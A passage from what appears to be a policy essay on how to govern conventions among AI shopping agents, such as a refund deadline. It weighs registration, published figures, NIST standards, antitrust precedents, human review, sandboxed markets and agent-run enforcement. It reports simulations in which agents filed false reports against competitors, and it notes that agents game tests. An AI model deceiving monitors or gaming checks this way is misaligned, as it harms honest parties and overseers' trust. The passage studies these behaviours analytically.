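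| A successor of the original | 40 | The original and its successor together |

The planners did the same work at the same times in all three runs, so nobody could tell from a technical log which rules applied, and lawmakers would have to choose. If a shop copied an agent with a bad record for refunds, the copy would start without that record under the first rule but could inherit it under a version of the third.

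A permanent record has drawbacks as well. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever, and cite research in which erasing old records improves some traders' results. Registration could also be a much heavier burden for people who run their own agents at home than for a large platform, which can spread the cost over millions of customers.

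In the refund case, registration would help least with the deadline. The customer already knows which shop sold her the kettle. The register would also identify the principals of all the other agents that follow the practice, but each could reply that its agent only did what the rest were doing, so nobody would be responsible for the convention even though someone was responsible for each settlement. Companies have begun to identify agents voluntarily, through protocols such as Visa's, but a legal duty to register remains a proposal.

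### Publishing what agents do

A regulator or a platform could sample completed dealings between agents, remove the names and publish findings such as "assistants accepted half refunds in 94% of complaints about kettles". It would have to study agents in groups, because tests of single agents can miss a collective bias. Praštalo's proposed record of trade usages is similar, and the search for norms on Moltbook suggests the analysis is feasible, but nobody yet runs such a service for shopping agents.

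Publication would give customers an answer to the first question, but it could also strengthen the habit it describes. In the refund version of the dinner game, the customer's assistant does best to accept half if it thinks the shop is more than two-thirds likely to insist on half. An assistant that put the chance at 60%, based on its own past complaints, would hold out for a full refund, but it would give in after reading the published figure of 94%. A shop could also cite that figure in court to argue that the customer should have known about the practice.

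The publisher could reduce this risk by printing people's legal rights next to the figures. In Britain, for example, a notice could say that a buyer normally has 30 days to reject faulty goods for a full refund. The publisher should also delay releasing the figures or group them broadly, since competitors can use detailed, current data on each other's terms to coordinate. The RealPage settlement has a similar safeguard.

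### Public standards work

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurements and technical standards, started a programme for AI agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: supporting industry-led standards, supporting community-developed open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. The public could respond to a request for information on security by 9 March and to a paper on identity by 2 April. NIST also planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption, starting in April.

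Its more recent publications deal with neighbouring subjects:

- In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. NIST's contributor was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for the centre that launched the initiative.
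- On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act.
- On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December.

All of this work is about security and identity. It could make agents safer to use, but an agent with a perfectly secure identity can still close a complaint after ten minutes, and the work does not address who bears the loss from that refund deadline.

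Standards bodies also have trouble keeping up with one another. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found that two independent proposals for authorising agents were both named AAuth. One had gone to the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity. The other would extend OAuth, the standard that lets an app act on a user's account without the user's password. A third project was under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force. A small business can't follow all of these, let alone influence them.

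Influence over a voluntary standard matters because the standard may not stay voluntary. Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions that by engaging early they may shape NIST's standards before those standards affect procurement and supervision. This advice is sensible for a bank, but households rarely send anyone to a listening session. The initiative's stated concerns are security, trust and "stunted adoption".

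The standards process does better on the five questions than a habit among agents. A standard has a text that anyone can read, an organisation that receives objections and a procedure for issuing a new version. If NIST or another body took up complaint handling, it could ask consumer groups how long a customer needs to reply. The meetings would take months or years, and agents would go on settling complaints in the meantime.

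### Competition law and private rule-makers

A published rule with an appeals procedure can still be illegal if competitors use it to shut others out. In the 1930s, American dress designers had no copyright in their designs, so many belonged to the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who broke the boycott. About 12,000 retailers signed up to the scheme. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court described the Guild as "in reality an extra-governmental agency" and upheld an order to stop these practices, ruling that the aim of preventing copying was no defence.

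*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned a private body that had some authority to police its trade. Harold Silver, a nonmember securities dealer in Dallas, relied on direct telephone lines to the exchange's member firms. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to cut the lines and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's power to regulate itself did not excuse this, because the exchange had given Silver no notice, no reasons and no chance to reply. In 1985 the Court limited the case by holding that a private group's lack of fair procedure does not by itself make an exclusion illegal.

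The third case is the closest to a technical protocol. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler safety code that most US states had written into law. Hydrolevel, a small company, had begun to win business with a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its leading rival, who sat on the society's boiler committee, helped draft an inquiry to the society about such devices, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting that they were unsafe. The rival's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable because its officials had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had gained nothing.

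A large retailer's engineer could similarly abuse an extension to a shopping protocol by writing a refund rule that only the retailer's own system could satisfy. *Hydrolevel* would give the organisation behind the protocol a reason to check the engineer's work. The Guild's case would be a useful precedent against marketplaces that agreed to exclude shops offering slower, more generous reviews.

These cases help mainly with the third and fifth questions, since they give an excluded business a court to complain to and someone to sue. They help less when nobody agreed on anything, because the ban on joint restraints has the same gap for refund habits as for prices that algorithms learn separately. A marketplace that acts alone also falls outside that ban, so a plaintiff would have to prove monopolisation, which is harder. Competition cases are also slow. Hydrolevel won 11 years after the letter,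 when it was already out of business.

### A route for people without agents

Another response is to guarantee that a customer can make a complaint herself, and reach a person, on terms no worse than an agent would get. Kolt's call to protect human agency is consistent with this, though he doesn't propose this particular right. Laws in other areas impose similar requirements. New York City makes most shops accept cash, and EU data protection law lets people ask for human review of some fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A dispute over half the price of a kettle may be too small to qualify for that review.

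Suppose a shop receives 10,000 complaints a month, 5% of customers ask for a person to review theirs, and each review costs £6. The shop would spend £3,000 a month, or 30p per complaint. It would also pay more refunds in full, which is the purpose of the measure.

The route to a person would protect even customers who never use it. The agents' convention costs the customer £20 on a £40 kettle, so she will ask for a person if doing so is less trouble to her than losing £20. If enough customers ask, the shop gains little from the convention. For any customer who knows about the route, the loss can't exceed the inconvenience of using it. The shop therefore has a reason to make the route tedious, so a regulator would have to check waiting times as well as whether the route exists.

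Assistants could undermine the arrangement by sending every complaint to the human desk. The shop would then need to confirm that the customer herself had asked, perhaps with an approval step like the one Poppy already has. A person who has no assistant, or distrusts hers, would need a way to prove who she is without one.

### Keeping agents' markets apart

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) having agents trade in partly separate markets, which they call sandboxes. They classify sandboxes by whether someone designed them and by their permeability, meaning how easily events inside affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. They think the world is heading towards a large, highly permeable agent economy that nobody designed.

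Agents could trade in a separate market with their own currency. Suppose two assistants want the same holiday flat for the same week. One customer cares more about being near the beach, so her assistant pays the other assistant in agent currency to withdraw, and the second assistant spends the payment on something its customer values more than the flat. Regulators could control how the currency converts into ordinary money, which would make it harder for a crash in the agents' market to spread beyond it. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

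Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a completely sealed market would be useless, since agents have to buy things that people want. Partial separation needs many firms to cooperate, because no single firm controls how permeable the economy is. A shop that keeps its agents behind the barrier may lose sales to one that doesn't. Separation also doesn't address the problem that some people have more capable assistants than others. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, and expect very frequent bargaining to widen the gap.

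A barrier works better for agents trading computing time or data with one another than for shopping. The kettle is in the customer's kitchen and her money is in pounds, so her refund has to cross the barrier straight away. For her, the useful part of the proposal would be a checkpoint at the barrier, where no settlement became final until she confirmed it. A shop could add that checkpoint without a new currency.

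### Building enforcement into the agents

Agents might also police one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in three simulations, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Half the agents in each were bad actors. Some ran on a model trained on unrelated bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, and others had instructions to win by any means. Every agent received written norms and could report violations by others.

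In the simplest version, any report removed its target from the market. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained on bad examples began to file false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. The system then removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the lake setting, the same agents trained on bad examples filed mostly accurate reports, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

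Ye and Steinhardt improved the system by giving each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *w*)

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that a checking model confirmed, and *w* is the total penalty for those it rejected. A newcomer starts at 2/3, and a report by a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. Reports by less reliable agents must add up to 2/3 before the system checks the target. The choice of penalty matters a great deal for an agent that lies in half of its reports:

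| Penalty for each false report | Reliability after 10 reports | Reliability after 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 3 for the first, 6 for the second, 9 for the third and so on | 0.13 | 0.01 |

With a flat penalty, a liar can keep some influence indefinitely by mixing true reports with false ones. Under the rising penalty, the liar would need six reports to trigger one check after ten reports, and about fifty after a hundred. The rising-penalty version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad actor that Ye and Steinhardt tried, but no version was best in all of them.

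Under the formula, an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes sees its score fall as its reports accumulate. An agent that is right nine times out of ten would score 0.73 after ten reports, 0.36 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. The problem hardly arose in the simulations, which lasted only 15 rounds, but a busy marketplace would have to stop counting old mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt also warn that a clever adversary could attack the checking model directly, but they did not test this.

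Choosing where the norms come from is a harder problem. The simulations used rules written by people, adapted from sources such as Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code for fisheries. If a marketplace let agents enforce whatever most agents do, they could penalise a shop's agent for being generous. The same enforcement could protect the customer if people first wrote a different norm, such as "do not close a complaint before the customer has seen it".

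Kolt considers a more ambitious version, in which agents would adopt Hart's internal point of view, treating the law as a standard for their own conduct. Such agents might respect a law's purpose even when nobody was checking. He doubts that developers can reliably build this, since agents often find ways to score well on a test without doing what it was meant to measure. Even an agent that respected every existing law could still follow the deadline wherever no law covered it.

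### The responses applied to the kettle

| Response | Questions it helps with | Main cost | Tried or proposed | Effect on the ten-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | None directly | Customers bear small losses | Current default | Stays unless a rival shop or a lawsuit ends it |
| Register agents | Who answers | New liability rules; a burden on small users | Voluntary identity checks exist; a legal duty is only proposed | Each settlement has a responsible principal, but the deadline does not |
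| Publish conventions | Learning of it | May strengthen the habit | Proposed | Customers can see it, and shops can cite it |
| Public standards | Learning, objecting, changing | Slow; favours those who can attend | Under way, but on security and identity | None until a body takes up refunds |
| Competition law | Objecting, who answers | Long cases; usually needs an agreement | Tried against human rule-makers | Reaches a boycott or a rigged standard, not a shared habit |
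| Route to a person | Avoiding, objecting | Staff time and checks on quality | Tried for cash and some automated decisions | The customer can ask for a full refund |
| Separate markets | Avoiding, in part | Needs many firms to cooperate | Proposed | She confirms the refund before it becomes final |
| Built-in enforcement | Changing, if people write the norms | False reports; may entrench a bad habit | Tried in simulations | Depends on which norm the agents enforce |

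Publishing figures is less dangerous when combined with a way for the customer to reach a person, because a shop then has trouble arguing that she had to accept the usual result. Registration could conflict with Poppy's separate identifiers, which protect customers' privacy, but a register could avoid this by recording the company behind each assistant and omitting the customer's name.

A shop that dislikes the deadline would find it costly to drop it alone. If the shops all agree to wait a day instead, they are competitors agreeing on terms of sale, and their lawyers will worry about competition law even though customers would benefit. A regulator could set the one-day minimum for all shops, but would then be accountable for that rule.
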